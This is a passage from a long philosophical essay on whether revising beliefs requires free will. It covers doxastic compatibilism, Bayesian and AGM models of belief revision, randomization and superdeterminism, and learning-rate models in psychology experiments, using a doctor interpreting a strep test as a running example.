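Matthias Steup argues that if determined actions can be free, so can determined beliefs, because most beliefs meet the conditions that compatibilists usually set for free action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it is mere "chauvinism" to say that responding to practical reasons makes people free but responding to evidence does not. He generally doesn't argue for compatibilism itself.

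Perrine's *Strong Internalism, Doxastic Involuntarism, and the Costs of Compatibilism* explains how this answers Alston's argument that people lack control over their beliefs. A prisoner may decide to leave his cell and find the door locked, whereas Alston's readers don't even decide to believe that the United States is a British colony, because they have so much evidence against it. Alston counts this as a lack of control because he thinks control requires being able to decide either way in exactly the same circumstances. Compatibilists don't require this for actions, so they have no reason to require it for beliefs. Perrine suggests instead that a person controls a belief if, in similar situations, they would tend to hold it when their reasons as a whole supported it, and not otherwise. For example, Perrine believes that he has hands, but he would stop believing it if he woke up with bandages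 at his elbows and nothing beyond them.

Sharon Ryan makes a similar point with an example. While driving, she sees a mother and child walking along the road, asks herself whether to run them over, and immediately decides not to. She could not run them over even for a million dollars, yet she drives on freely. She concludes that being unable to believe that the sky is green does not make her unfree in disbelieving it.

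The example shows that being unable to do something is compatible with freely doing the opposite, but it is less persuasive as a reason to think that beliefs are voluntary. In driving on, Ryan carries out a decision, and although she would not hit anyone for money, she could easily take a different road for it. She could not believe even something harmless for money, such as McHugh's example that it rained on Aristotle's thirtieth birthday. Schmitt (2015), in *Freedom and (theoretical) Reason*, also denies that Steup can infer from compatibilism that belief is voluntary. One of the reasons Schmitt gives is akrasia, or going against one's own better judgement. People often eat a second dessert they think they shouldn't, but Schmitt holds that nobody can do the equivalent with a belief.

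McHugh thinks beliefs are free in the way intentions are, while accepting that they are not free in the way actions are. People control their actions by forming intentions and carrying them out. They cannot control their beliefs that way. They cannot, for example, decide to postpone a belief for five minutes or hold it only on Tuesdays. As Hieronymi's marriage example suggested, they cannot control their intentions that way either, yet they are responsible for what they intend. Someone who intends to betray a friend is at fault even if the opportunity never comes.

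Conor McHugh calls the control we have over both beliefs and intentions "attitudinal control". We exercise it when we revise an attitude directly in response to what we take to be reasons, usually by reasoning. He also argues that some revision must work this way. If reaching a conclusion always required an intention to reach it, forming that intention would require a further intention, and reasoning could never start. So people must be able to make up their minds without first deciding to, whether or not determinism is true.

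Booth objects that anyone who acts intentionally thereby acts freely, which leaves no separate kind of freedom for McHugh to describe. McHugh replies that the compulsive hand-washer intends to wash her hands and does so, and that her problem is that she cannot avoid forming this intention. Booth suggests that such people lack genuine intentions, but then it is hard to explain why she walks to the sink and turns on the tap.

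A further worry is that emotions respond to reasons too. A hiker's fear of a snake normally disappears when he sees that it is a piece of rope, but it sounds odd to say that he was free to be afraid. McHugh accepts that we have as much control over fear as his account requires. Anyone who finds this too generous could call responsiveness to reasons a capacity and reserve the word "freedom" for actions. This choice of words would not affect the doctor's ability to revise her beliefs.

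### Being right without being able to go wrong

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith approach freedom of belief through conversation in *Freedom in Belief and Desire* (1996). When two doctors seriously argue about whether a drug is safe, each treats the other as able to recognise good evidence and believe what it supports. If one thought the other lacked this capacity, she might still hope that medication would change his mind, but there would be little point in giving him reasons. Pettit and Smith mean by freedom this capacity to believe rightly, not an ability to believe whatever one likes.

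This helps explain what is right in Epicurus's complaint that believers in necessity argue as if their opponents were responsible for talking nonsense. Arguing with someone presupposes something about them, but a determinist can consistently presuppose that her opponent can respond to evidence and has failed to do so this time.

Susan Wolf had already defended an asymmetry of this kind for actions in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980). If a friend says he couldn't resist buying you a present, you don't think him any less generous, but "I couldn't resist" would be an excuse if he had stolen your wallet. Wolf concludes that people can deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons even if they could not have done otherwise, but deserve blame only if they were able to do the right thing. Applied to belief, her view implies that a doctor who accepts a clear test result for good reasons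 doesn't need to be able to reject it. Anyone who agrees will also doubt the principle that "ought" implies "able not to", on which Lockie's argument seemed to depend.

Wolf's asymmetry is less useful to a determinist who wants to blame people for their mistakes. In a deterministic world, the doctor who dismissed the liver trial could not, in the strict sense, have believed rightly. If blame requires that strict ability, people in such a world could deserve credit for being right but never blame for being wrong. Compatibilists avoid this result by holding that a general capacity to respond to evidence is enough for blame, even when someone fails to use it. This disagreement is about people who fail to revise their beliefs, so it doesn't affect the doctor who revises hers well.

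### Whether a state that cannot change is a belief

Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that the ability to revise is part of what makes something a belief. Her argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it has some rational obligation to revise the belief.
2. Anyone who has a rational obligation to revise a mental state is able to do so with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.

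It follows that anyone who has strong evidence against one of their beliefs can revise it. If they cannot revise it, it is something other than a belief, such as an assumption or a pretence.

Helton supports the second premise with examples of people who lack a skill. Someone who cannot read Mandarin has no rational obligation to correct a belief just by looking at a Mandarin text, even though she could take lessons. A mathematician at the limit of her powers may have all the evidence she needs for a difficult conclusion, but Helton thinks she is not obliged to draw it if she cannot.

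Helton accepts a surprising consequence of this view. Sheryl learns from good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her mind intact except that she cannot revise this one opinion. The market moves to Sundays, and she sees the flyers, hears about it from friends, and even comes across it one Sunday. She still turns up every Friday to shop. Helton concludes that Sheryl doesn't *believe* that the market is on Fridays.

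Most people would probably say that Sheryl's opinion is a belief, since she sincerely asserts it and plans her week around it. Helton replies that people can also assert, act on and reason from a long-running fantasy without believing it. But Sheryl's opinion began as an ordinary belief, and she has no motive for pretending. It seems at least as natural to say that it is a belief that has stopped working properly. In that case one of Helton's premises is false, because either Sheryl has no obligation to revise her belief or she has one she cannot fulfil.

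Much depends on what "able" means. Helton describes a juror who dislikes a defendant so much that he concentrates on the incriminating evidence and becomes convinced, against the evidence as a whole, that the defendant is guilty. If determinism is true, the juror could not, in the strict sense, have revised his opinion. So if believers had to be able to revise their beliefs in that sense, his opinion would not be a belief. More generally, no opinion that someone in a deterministic world failed to revise in the face of strong evidence would count as a belief, with the absurd result that prejudice would be impossible.

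Helton avoids this result by explaining abilities in terms of what people would do across a range of situations where their overall psychology is similar. Their mechanisms and skills stay fixed across these situations, but other mental states can vary, including the juror's dislike. If he would revise his opinion without the dislike, he has the ability to revise it. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier version of the paper, Helton compares such abilities to the fragility of a glass in thick padding. The glass is still fragile even though it won't break when struck. Similarly, strong emotion can stop someone from changing their mind even though they have the ability to do so.

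This is a version of the conditional sense, so people can have the ability in a deterministic world. Using it doesn't have to be voluntary either. Helton compares revising a belief to recognising a loved one's voice, which people can do without deciding to.

### Responding to evidence without looking for it

In *Against Doxastic Compatibilism*, Peels (2013) grants that people have reasons-responsive control over their beliefs, but argues that this control is not enough to make them responsible for what they believe. In *The Influence View on Responsible Belief*, Peels (2018) repeats a thought experiment from his 2017 book. He imagines creatures who form roughly the same beliefs as we do when they have the same experiences, but who cannot influence what they believe. They cannot gather evidence, decide to think about a question or work on becoming more open-minded. Peels thinks it would be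 unfair to hold them responsible for their beliefs, because neither their evidence nor the way they process it is up to them. In his view, people are responsible for their beliefs because of what they do, or fail to do, to influence them.

Levy replies that influence is valuable only because it improves responsiveness. Deciding to gather more evidence helps if the decision responds to reasons, but an intention that doesn't respond to reasons would just add randomness. He also denies that the creatures are puppets of their mechanisms. The mechanisms are part of them, so when the mechanisms track the evidence, the creatures do too. Peels answers that a robot's mechanisms are also part of the robot, and that this doesn't make it an agent. He agrees that his creatures have some control, but asks what kind of control is enough for responsibility.

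Kalis and Schaubroeck (2018), in *Control over Our Beliefs?*, deny that the creatures respond to reasons. They compare the creatures to thermostats, which, like the thermometer, don't regard anything as a reason. But Peels's creatures may not differ from us in this way. If they form roughly the same beliefs as we do, some of their beliefs will be about which evidence supports which conclusion.

Their other objection is that Peels explains responsibility for actions, not beliefs. A prime minister who should have known about a fraud could have ordered an investigation, and may deserve blame for not doing so. But suppose he would also have stumbled on proof of the fraud if he had ordered orange juice instead of coffee that morning. Nobody would say he should have known about it for *that* reason. Peels can reply that the prime minister had a duty to investigate but no duty to order juice. Peels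 has more difficulty with Kalis and Schaubroeck's example of Holocaust deniers, whom people seem to blame mainly for rejecting the evidence in front of them, regardless of whether they looked for more.

Peels's position also leads back to the dispute about free action. Levy imagines Chen, who grew up with narrow-minded parents and later became open-minded. She must first have come to believe that she was narrow-minded, and on Peels's view the evidence forced that belief on her. Peels replies that, given her free will, it was still up to her whether to do anything about it. He argues in *Does doxastic responsibility entail the ability to believe otherwise?* that responsibility for a belief does require this ability, partly because we normally excuse people for what they could not avoid. An incompatibilist will say that Chen could not have avoided anything she did if determinism is true.

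The creatures can still revise their beliefs. Peels stipulates that they respond to new experiences about as well as we do, and denies only that they are responsible for the resulting beliefs. If such creatures are possible, revising a belief on evidence doesn't require even the freedom to look for evidence.

Perrine agrees that reasons-responsiveness answers Alston, but argues that it conflicts with strong internalism, the view that only facts a person can access determine what they ought to believe. The doctor can usually tell what her evidence is, but whether her belief would have changed in other situations depends on how her mind works, and she may be unable to discover that by reflection. Perrine allows that a more modest internalism avoids the problem, though he thinks it loses much of the original view's appeal. The objection gives strong internalists who accept reasons-responsiveness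 a reason to worry, but it would apply equally if determinism were false.

### Criticising a belief without blaming the believer

Richard Feldman argues that people ought to follow their evidence whether or not they have voluntary control over their beliefs. He compares this to the standards that come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, and a teacher who cannot do so still falls short. Feldman treats believing as a role that everyone has, and following the evidence as the right way to perform it.

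Philippe Chuard and Nicholas Southwood question a different step, from "can" to "can voluntarily". Helton, who adopts their argument, points out that people can understand speech and tell a dog from a cat, though they don't do these things by choice. So even if "ought" implies "can", the doctor may be obligated to respond to a test result even though she cannot help responding to it. Similarly, a woman who has hurt a friend ought to feel remorse, and if she only pretended to feel it, her friend could reasonably be hurt again. Yet probably no one can feel an emotion just by deciding to.

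The two approaches differ over the patient who thinks the nurses are poisoning him. On Feldman's view, he ought to stop believing it even if he is completely unable to. If obligations require some ability, even an involuntary one, he may have no obligation to stop. On either view, his belief is false and his evidence doesn't support it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether failing to meet these standards can deserve blame. Helton thinks it can, because ignoring evidence may show that a person cares too little about the truth. McHugh rejects this kind of explanation. He argues that a person whose brain injury has left them unable to care about others' suffering may have a bad character, but they are not responsible for it, because they can't help it. Helton adds that even when someone is blameworthy, it may not be appropriate for others to blame them.

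Free will sceptics can criticise beliefs without settling this dispute. Levy, one such sceptic, denies that anyone is morally responsible for anything, including their beliefs. He still thinks it is worth studying how well people respond to reasons, because understanding this can help them respond better.

Suppose a doctor at the end of a thirty-hour shift glances at a positive strip and tells his patient that it is only a virus. A sceptical colleague can tell him that he is wrong, that the strip is good evidence of strep throat, and that he misses things when he is tired. These criticisms concern his belief, his evidence and how he reached his conclusion, and do not imply that he deserves to suffer for his mistake or that his colleague should resent him. They also give him new reasons, and he can respond by looking at the strip again. Such criticism would not work with the deluded patient,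 who needs treatment more than argument.

The colleague can also ask the tired doctor to explain himself. Kalis and Schaubroeck, following the philosopher Richard Moran, note that it makes sense to ask people why they believe something because beliefs, unlike bodily sensations, are responses to reasons. The doctor is answerable for his diagnosis in this sense even if nobody deserves blame. If the sceptic also wants to say that the doctor *ought* to have reached a different conclusion, she needs either a standard like Feldman's, which applies even to people who cannot meet it, or an "ought" that requires only the conditional ability to do better.

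## What formal models of learning require of the learner

A doctor who responds to evidence would have concluded something else if the evidence had been different. Logicians and statisticians have made this idea exact by pairing each thing a learner might discover with what she should believe afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the real insight of the main models of outright belief is that a list of someone's current beliefs does not adequately represent her state of mind, because it omits how she is disposed to change them when she learns something new. Someone with such dispositions can conclude otherwise in the conditional sense. If learning also required the ability to conclude otherwise in the strict sense, one would expect the models to need it somewhere.

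### The strep test in numbers

The best-known rule for revising credences is conditionalization. Under this rule, a person's new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in it given the evidence she has just learned.

Suppose the doctor works in a clinic where one in ten patients with a sore throat has strep, so her credence before the test is 10 per cent. The test is positive for 90 per cent of patients with strep and for 5 per cent of patients without it. Among 1,000 patients, 100 have strep, and 90 of those test positive. Another 45 positive results come from the 900 patients without strep. So 90 of the 135 positive results are correct, and her credence after a positive result should be about 67 per cent:

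P(strep | positive) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

Of the 865 patients who test negative, 10 have strep, so after a negative result her credence should fall to about 1.2 per cent.

The formula is Bayes's theorem, which relates credences she holds at the same time. Before she looks at the strip, she already thinks that strep is 67 per cent likely *if* the strip is positive. Conditionalization is the further rule that when she sees a positive strip, her credence in strep should become 67 per cent.

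The updating rule is a function from the learner's old credences and her evidence to her new credences, so the same inputs always give the same output. A deterministic process, such as a pocket calculator, can compute it. The rule does not require that she could have reached a different number from the same inputs, and she would have broken the rule if she had.

It doesn't follow that real doctors are deterministic. The inputs leave out almost everything about the doctor, such as how well she slept, and two doctors with the same credences might react differently to the same strip. The rule also doesn't set the doctor's initial credence. A doctor who began at 30 per cent would end at about 89 per cent after a positive result. But the doctors' disagreement shrinks with more evidence, because each positive result multiplies the odds of strep by 18 (0.9 divided by 0.05), whatever the odds were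 before. After a second positive result, if the two tests don't tend to make the same mistakes, their credences would be about 97 and 99 per cent.

### What chance would add

Suppose that there were some chance that the doctor would not respond to the result. One way to measure the effect is by squared error. If the patient has strep, her error is the square of the distance between her credence and 1, and if not, it is the square of the distance between her credence and 0. Averaging over the patients she expects to see gives these figures:

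| What the doctor does | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Always updates on the result | 0.040 |
| Ignores the result a random tenth of the time | 0.045 |
| Never updates | 0.090 |

The reason is a simple piece of algebra. If the evidence makes the probability of strep *p*, and her credence is *c*, her expected squared error is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The first term is the uncertainty that the test leaves, which she can't avoid. The second is the penalty for holding a credence other than *p*, and it is zero only when *c* equals *p*. (These are expectations based on her original figures. If the test were worse than she thinks, ignoring it might turn out better.)

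Libertarians can reply that free will is not randomness. Roderick Chisholm, for example, argued in *Human Freedom and the Self* (1964) that when people act freely, they themselves cause what they do, and no earlier event makes them cause it. A doctor with this kind of freedom sees how strong the evidence is and freely follows it, rather than choosing at random whether to believe a test, so the figure of 0.045 doesn't describe her.

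This is a fair reply, and the calculation does not refute libertarianism. But the penalty depends only on how far her credence is from *p*, not on why. If she freely departs from *p*, her penalty is the same as for a random lapse of the same size. If she never departs from it, her expected error is 0.040, the same as that of a doctor whom earlier causes always lead to update. The ability to ignore good evidence adds nothing to her accuracy, even if she never uses it. A libertarian might say that it adds something else, such as credit for getting the answer right, but that would make freedom a requirement for deserving praise, not for learning.

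Chance can be useful earlier, when people collect evidence. If the doctor wants to know how often her strips are wrong, she should choose swabs for the laboratory at random rather than send only the ones she already doubts. But once she has the results, she gains nothing by responding to them at random.

### Selecting what to give up

Conditionalization is a rule for degrees of confidence, but people also believe things outright, and new information sometimes contradicts those beliefs. The standard model of how they should respond is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains.

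Suppose the doctor believes *p*, that her patient has strep throat. She also believes that if *p* then *q*, where *q* is that the laboratory will grow the bacteria from his swab. She therefore believes *q*. Then the laboratory reports that nothing grew. In AGM, she revises her beliefs in two steps:

*K* ∗ not-*q* = (*K* ÷ *q*) + not-*q*

*K* is the set of the learner's old beliefs. She first removes *q*, along with whatever else must go so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply *q*. She then adds not-*q* and everything that follows from it together with the beliefs she kept.

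The difficulty is in the first step. She wants to lose as few beliefs as possible, so she considers the largest parts of *K* that don't imply *q*, which logicians call remainders. If her beliefs concern only *p*, *q* and combinations of the two, there are exactly two remainders. One keeps *p* and drops the conditional, and the other keeps the conditional and drops *p*. A *selection function* picks out the best remainder, or several if they are equally good, and she keeps only what the selected remainders have in common. There are three possible results:

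- If it selects the remainder with *p*, she still believes that the patient has strep, and concludes that the culture missed it.
- If it selects the remainder with the conditional, she concludes that he doesn't have strep.
- If it selects both, she is left with no opinion on whether he has strep.

Logic alone doesn't favour any of these results, and no good policy ignores what the beliefs are about. Someone who always selected a single remainder would have an opinion, after every such conflict, on every question her language can express. If she always selected all of them instead, she would keep only what follows from the new information, so a surprising laboratory report would make the doctor give up her belief about her patient's name.

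Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how "entrenched" they are, which depends on how much they explain and how useful they are in inquiry. In his account, people should give up the least entrenched beliefs first, and usually keep a law of nature rather than a single fact. A doctor who regards the link between strep and positive cultures as well established would therefore give up her diagnosis of strep if the culture came back negative.

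The German philosopher Hans Rott treated "selection" in AGM as a kind of choice. Economists use choice functions to describe what a person picks from different menus, and they ask whether the choices are consistent. For example, someone who picks a pear from a bowl of apples, pears and plums should still pick a pear when the plums are gone. In *Change, Choice and Inference* (2001), Rott showed that conditions of this kind correspond to AGM's rules for changing beliefs. Someone who follows those rules selects among possibilities the way a consistent shopper selects among fruit. Rott took this as a sign that practical and theoretical reason are fundamentally the same, and that practical reason comes first. Erik Olsson replied in 2003 that the correspondence is only a formal analogy and does not establish either claim.

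Even if Rott is right, this kind of "choice" doesn't require free will. A choice function only pairs each menu with a selection, and its consistency depends on how the selections relate to one another. A program that always picks the cheapest item on a list is consistent. One of the two traditions behind AGM came from computer science, where programmers needed ways to update databases. In 1983, Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi proposed giving database entries different priorities. A database that deletes its lowest-priority entry to avoid a contradiction makes a selection in the formal sense.

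When two remainders are equally good, AGM lets the learner select both and suspend judgement. The doctor doesn't have to break the tie, so she needs no special freedom to do so. Logicians have also studied indeterministic versions of belief revision, in which the same beliefs and the same information allow more than one result. These models don't require that a particular learner be able to reach every permitted result.

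### Van Fraassen and the room for the will

Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, argued that the will helps to form opinions where the rules leave questions open. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), he compared stating one's credence to making a promise. On this view, when the doctor says that strep is 67 per cent likely, she is making a commitment rather than merely reporting her state of mind. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), he argued that rationality forbids certain combinations of opinions but seldom dictates a single one, so people may believe whatever they are not rationally compelled to disbelieve.

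Part of his case concerns bets. Suppose the doctor plans to raise her credence to 80 per cent after a positive result instead of 67, perhaps because strep would explain the patient's symptoms so neatly. A bookmaker who knows her plan can take her money in three steps:

1. Before the test, the bookmaker buys a bet from her for $66.67. She will owe $100 if the patient has strep, but the deal is off if the test is negative. By her current credences, this is a fair price.
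2. The bookmaker also sells her, for $1.35, a bet that pays $10 if the test is positive. This too is a fair price, because she thinks a positive result is 13.5 per cent likely.
3. If the test is positive, her credence rises to 80 per cent, and she considers $80 a fair price for buying back the first bet. The bookmaker sells it to her.

If the test is negative, she loses $1.35. If it is positive, she loses $13.33 on the first bet and makes $8.65 on the second, for a net loss of $4.68. She loses money either way, even though she considered every price fair.

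Van Fraassen accepted that anyone who adopts a rule in advance for revising their credences should therefore adopt conditionalization. But the bookmaker has to know the rule to set up the bets beforehand. If the doctor has no rule and simply finds herself 80 per cent confident when she sees the strip, nobody can set up those bets. Van Fraassen concluded that a rational person need not follow any such rule.

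The rule also gives no guidance in some cases. Conditionalization cannot raise a credence of zero, and it doesn't apply to a possibility the doctor has never thought of. If her patients turn out to have an unknown disease, she has to assign it a credence, and the formula doesn't determine how high that credence should be.

So van Fraassen is right that evidence and rules do not settle every opinion, but what they leave open may still have causes. The idea of a new disease may simply occur to the doctor in the shower, and her temperament, her training or a colleague's remark could settle how seriously she takes it. To show that revision requires free will in the strict sense, one would have to add that earlier causes never settle what the rules leave open. The argument about bets does not support this. Where the doctor already has the relevant credences, as she does with the strep test, she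 can revise them by conditionalization without any further act of will.

### Assigning patients in a trial

The doctor also relies on evidence that other people have collected. Suppose researchers test a new medicine for sore throats by giving it to some patients and not to others. If they happen to give it to those who would have recovered quickly anyway, it will look effective even if it is made of chalk. The assignment of patients to groups therefore has to be statistically independent of their hidden traits:

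P(hidden state | settings) = P(hidden state)

The "settings" are the assignments, and the "hidden state" is whatever else affects recovery. If half of the patients would recover quickly without the medicine, about half of those who receive it should be such patients.

Even a large sample can mislead if the way it was chosen is not independent of what is being measured. Waegell and McQueen (2025), in *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories*, recall that the *Literary Digest* polled 2.4 million American voters in 1936 and found that 57 per cent would vote for the Republican, Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won by 62 per cent to 37. The magazine had reached mostly wealthy people, and wealth affected how they voted.

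It may seem that independence requires either real randomness or a researcher's free choice. But most computers produce "random" numbers by ordinary arithmetic, as in this toy version for sixteen patients. Start with 7. To get each new number, multiply the last one by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. The results are:

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4

The eight patients whose number is 8 or more get the medicine. If every second patient through the door, beginning with the first, would have recovered quickly anyway, then four of those quick recoverers get the medicine and four do not. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients would have recovered quickly without it. That is also the proportion among all sixteen, so the equation holds exactly, even though arithmetic fixed every assignment in advance.

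The same numbers can also produce badly unbalanced groups. They alternate between odd and even, so if the researchers had given the medicine to everyone with an odd number, all eight of the quick recoverers would have received it. Both methods are deterministic and differ only in how the assignments line up with the patients. A perfectly random coin could also put all the quick recoverers in one group, though this is very unlikely.

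Events can also be statistically independent in a fully deterministic world. Baas and Le Bihan (2020), in *What does the world look like according to superdeterminism?*, describe a proof by Detlef Dürr and Stefan Teufel about the Galton board, an upright board in which balls bounce left or right off rows of pegs. Newton's laws determine every bounce, but the balls pile up at the bottom as if each bounce were a separate coin toss, unless they start in some very special arrangement. (If they all entered at exactly the same spot, they would all end up in the same box.) The starting positions depend on earlier events, so the result ultimately requires that the universe did not begin in a very special state.

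Waegell (2026), in *On measurement, superdeterminism, free will, and contextuality*, proposes a standard for independence that two things can meet even in a deterministic theory that gives them common causes. Part of the standard is that the theory must define a plausible result for every measurement the experimenters might have made, including those they didn't. In the medicine trial, the theory must define how a treated patient would have done without the medicine. This requires the conditional sense of "otherwise", which a deterministic theory can satisfy.

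### Superdeterminism

A few physicists deny that independence holds in certain quantum experiments based on the work of the physicist John Bell. Researchers create pairs of particles, send each pair's particles to two distant detectors, and choose a setting for each detector. Bell showed that agreement between the results is limited if two assumptions are true. The first is locality, which roughly means that what happens at one detector has no immediate effect at the other. The second is that the hidden state of the particles is independent of the settings. In a common version of the experiment, these assumptions keep a certain measure of agreement at or below 2. Quantum mechanics allows it to reach about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found values above 2.

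Most interpretations of quantum mechanics respond by giving up locality. Superdeterminism keeps locality and gives up independence instead, so that

P(hidden state | settings) ≠ P(hidden state)

Physicists often call independence the "free will" or "free choice" assumption, which suggests that experimenters need free will to learn anything from their experiments. But they have chosen settings using sources such as computer-generated numbers, light from stars in the Milky Way and the pixels of popular films. In one experiment, about 100,000 people supplied the choices. Baas and Le Bihan object that those who rely on human choices simply assume that free choices would be independent of the particles.

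That assumption could be false. Waegell and McQueen imagine goblins who find out which settings the experimenter will choose and then supply particles to match. Even if she chooses freely, her samples will mislead her. The toy generator, by contrast, achieves independence without anyone choosing the individual assignments. So free will is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence.

Many critics think that giving up independence would ruin science. *The Burden of Fundamentality* (Cafiero, Molinari and Hance, 2026) recounts an analogy in which Tim Maudlin compares superdeterminists to a defender of the tobacco industry. The defender first says that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that something else makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer. When researchers assign animals to smoke at random and the exposed animals develop cancer, the defender replies that the random assignment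 must somehow have put the cancer-prone animals in the exposed group. Aaronson's *On tardigrades, superdeterminism, and the struggle for sanity* mentions a version in which a demon ruins medical trials by tampering with the random number generator.

Baas and Le Bihan also argue that superdeterminism undermines its own evidence. Physicists consider superdeterminism because experiments have given surprising results. But to draw conclusions from many runs of an experiment, they assume that the runs are independent of one another and that their samples are fair. Someone who rejects independence in general cannot justifiably rely on those results.

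This resembles the old charge that determinism defeats itself, but it is a better objection to a theory on which random sampling generally fails. Such a theory would give the doctor a specific reason to distrust the trials behind her strip test. Ordinary determinism implies only that the strips, the patients and the doctor's beliefs all have causes, not that those causes make the samples unrepresentative.

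Superdeterminists can reply that independence fails only in quantum experiments of this kind. Hossenfelder (2020), in *Superdeterminism*, argues that scientists assume independence in medical trials because the assumption works there. Supposing that it fails in tobacco experiments on mice explains nothing, because the same move could fit any data. But its success with mice doesn't show that it holds for particles, and she considers it very unlikely that such a quantum effect would survive in objects as large as mice.

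Baas and Le Bihan had called this restricted view a dead end. They noted that experimenters can choose detector settings with any system that behaves independently elsewhere, such as a coin. They argued that either something must prevent people from using such systems in quantum experiments, or the systems must stop behaving independently as soon as anyone does. Waegell and McQueen disagree because the same coin tosses could assign patients in a drug trial and choose the settings in a quantum experiment, and give a fair sample of patients but an unfair sample of particles. Independence is a relation between two things, so the coins can be independent of the patients but not of the particles. In the toy trial, for example, the odd and even numbers would have been harmless if the patients had arrived in a different order.

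The reply makes the restricted view consistent but not plausible. Waegell and McQueen still want its defenders to explain what links the particles to the settings and why the link is missing elsewhere. They consider superdeterminism conspiratorial because nature would systematically mislead experimenters about what they can do. They call it "pre-scientific" rather than unscientific.

Cafiero and colleagues are harsher on defenders who say that the hidden variables belong to a future theory of everything, and that this is why ordinary experiments never reveal the link. An odd exception can be acceptable when a wider theory explains it. In their example, a chemist finds that a reaction gives off slightly more heat than predicted, but only when a person is in the room, and body heat turns out to be the reason. Superdeterminists have not yet produced the wider theory. Cafiero and colleagues allow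 that some form of superdeterminism might still be true, but argue that superdeterminists assume their view is fundamental to protect it from objections, when they ought to show that it is.

Baas and Le Bihan hold that superdeterminism threatens free will no more than any other deterministic theory does. Waegell and McQueen reply that this depends on the kind of compatibilism. In an ordinary deterministic world, an experimenter who had wanted to use a different setting on the same particles would have done so. In some superdeterministic worlds, she would have got different particles, so she lacks even this conditional ability to do otherwise. This is not a problem for compatibilists who think that free will depends on how a person's desires fit together rather than on having alternatives.

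### Understanding a rule and being bound by it

Suppose the doctor leaves a card at the front desk that says, "If the strip is positive, write 67 per cent. If it is negative, write 1 per cent." A receptionist who understands nothing about strep throat could use the card to write down the same numbers as the doctor, to the nearest whole per cent, and her answers would conform to conditionalization.

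If the share of patients with strep rose to three in ten, the doctor would write 89 per cent after a positive result, but the receptionist would still write 67. A longer card could include instructions for this, though, and a program could calculate the answer for any rate of infection. Bayes's rule specifies the right number, but not when a system that produces the right numbers begins to understand what they are about. So a deterministic process's ability to compute the rule doesn't prove that it can or can't grasp a reason.

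The models also don't establish that anyone is obliged to follow them. Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, distinguishes a formal constraint, which people may satisfy or violate, from the claim that violating it would be irrational. One such constraint, AGM's Preservation, requires people to keep all their beliefs whenever new information is compatible with them. Lin tests it with a story about three composers. A woman believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots, so she stops believing that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet is French, since either belief might be wrong. She still believes that Satie is French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie were compatriots too. This is compatible with everything she now believes, because for all she knows Verdi was French. All three composers must then share a nationality, which might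 be Italian, so it seems reasonable for her to stop believing that Satie is French. If so, she violates Preservation without being irrational.

Defenders of AGM may be able to explain this case away, but Lin argues that even people who favor Preservation shouldn't apply it to everyone at every moment. Suppose someone once gave up a belief for no good reason and adopted its opposite. She now remembers the mistake and receives new, unrelated information. Preservation requires her to keep the bad belief, even though correcting it is sensible. Lin concludes that most theories of belief revision are only about perfectly rational, idealized thinkers, and that what they imply for everyone else still has to be explained.

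AGM also describes people who believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which no human can do. If "ought" implies "can", nobody is obliged to do this, whether or not determinism is true. Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s supplied much of the framework, offered a less demanding reading, in which the set contains what a person is *committed* to believing, not what she actually believes. A doctor who believes that all her patients have had a test, and that Mr Jones is her patient, is committed to believing that Mr Jones has had one, even if she hasn't drawn that conclusion.

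Lockie and his critics would disagree about whether such a commitment is also a duty, but the mathematics is the same on both views.

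## Experiments on learning with and without a choice

Psychologists often compare what people learn from "free" choices, which they make themselves, with what they learn from "forced" or "instructed" ones, which an experimenter or a computer makes for them. Neither label has anything to do with freedom from causes. Sidarus, Palminteri and Chambon (2019), in *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, found that irrelevant arrows on the screen influenced participants' free choices. People picked the direction shown by the arrows 52.7 per cent of the time, slightly but reliably more than half. Earlier causes might settle both what people pick and how they respond to what is imposed on them, so comparing the two cannot test determinism, but it can test whether people need to make a choice to revise what they expect.

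### The reward task and its learning rule

Most of these experiments use a simple game. Two symbols appear on a screen, and the participant picks one and wins or loses a point. One symbol may win more often than the other, but nobody tells her which, so she has to learn from the results. The usual model of how she learns is a single rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

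The estimate is the number of points she expects from a symbol, and the part in brackets is the difference between the outcome and that estimate. The learning rate is the fraction of this difference that she adds to her estimate. With a rate of 0 she would ignore the outcome, and with a rate of 1 her new estimate would equal the latest outcome.

A learner can have one rate for good surprises and another for bad ones. Suppose that a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, that she starts with an estimate of 0, and that her rates are 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses. She picks a symbol twice, winning and then losing:

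- After the win: 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.3
- After the loss: 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.3) = 0.17

She has won once and lost once, but her estimate of the symbol is still positive. If her rate had been 0.2 for both, she would have ended at −0.04, close to where she started. The difference persists with more experience. If she keeps picking a symbol that wins half the time, her estimate will hover around 0.5, where her upward and downward corrections cancel out on average. That estimate would be right for a symbol that wins three times in four.

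Researchers cannot observe learning rates directly, so they infer them from a participant's picks. They assume that she usually, but not always, picks the symbol with the higher estimate, and they find the rates that make her actual series of picks most probable. The assumption includes chance because the researchers cannot predict every pick, and it does not imply that her picks have no causes.

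### Learning from chosen options

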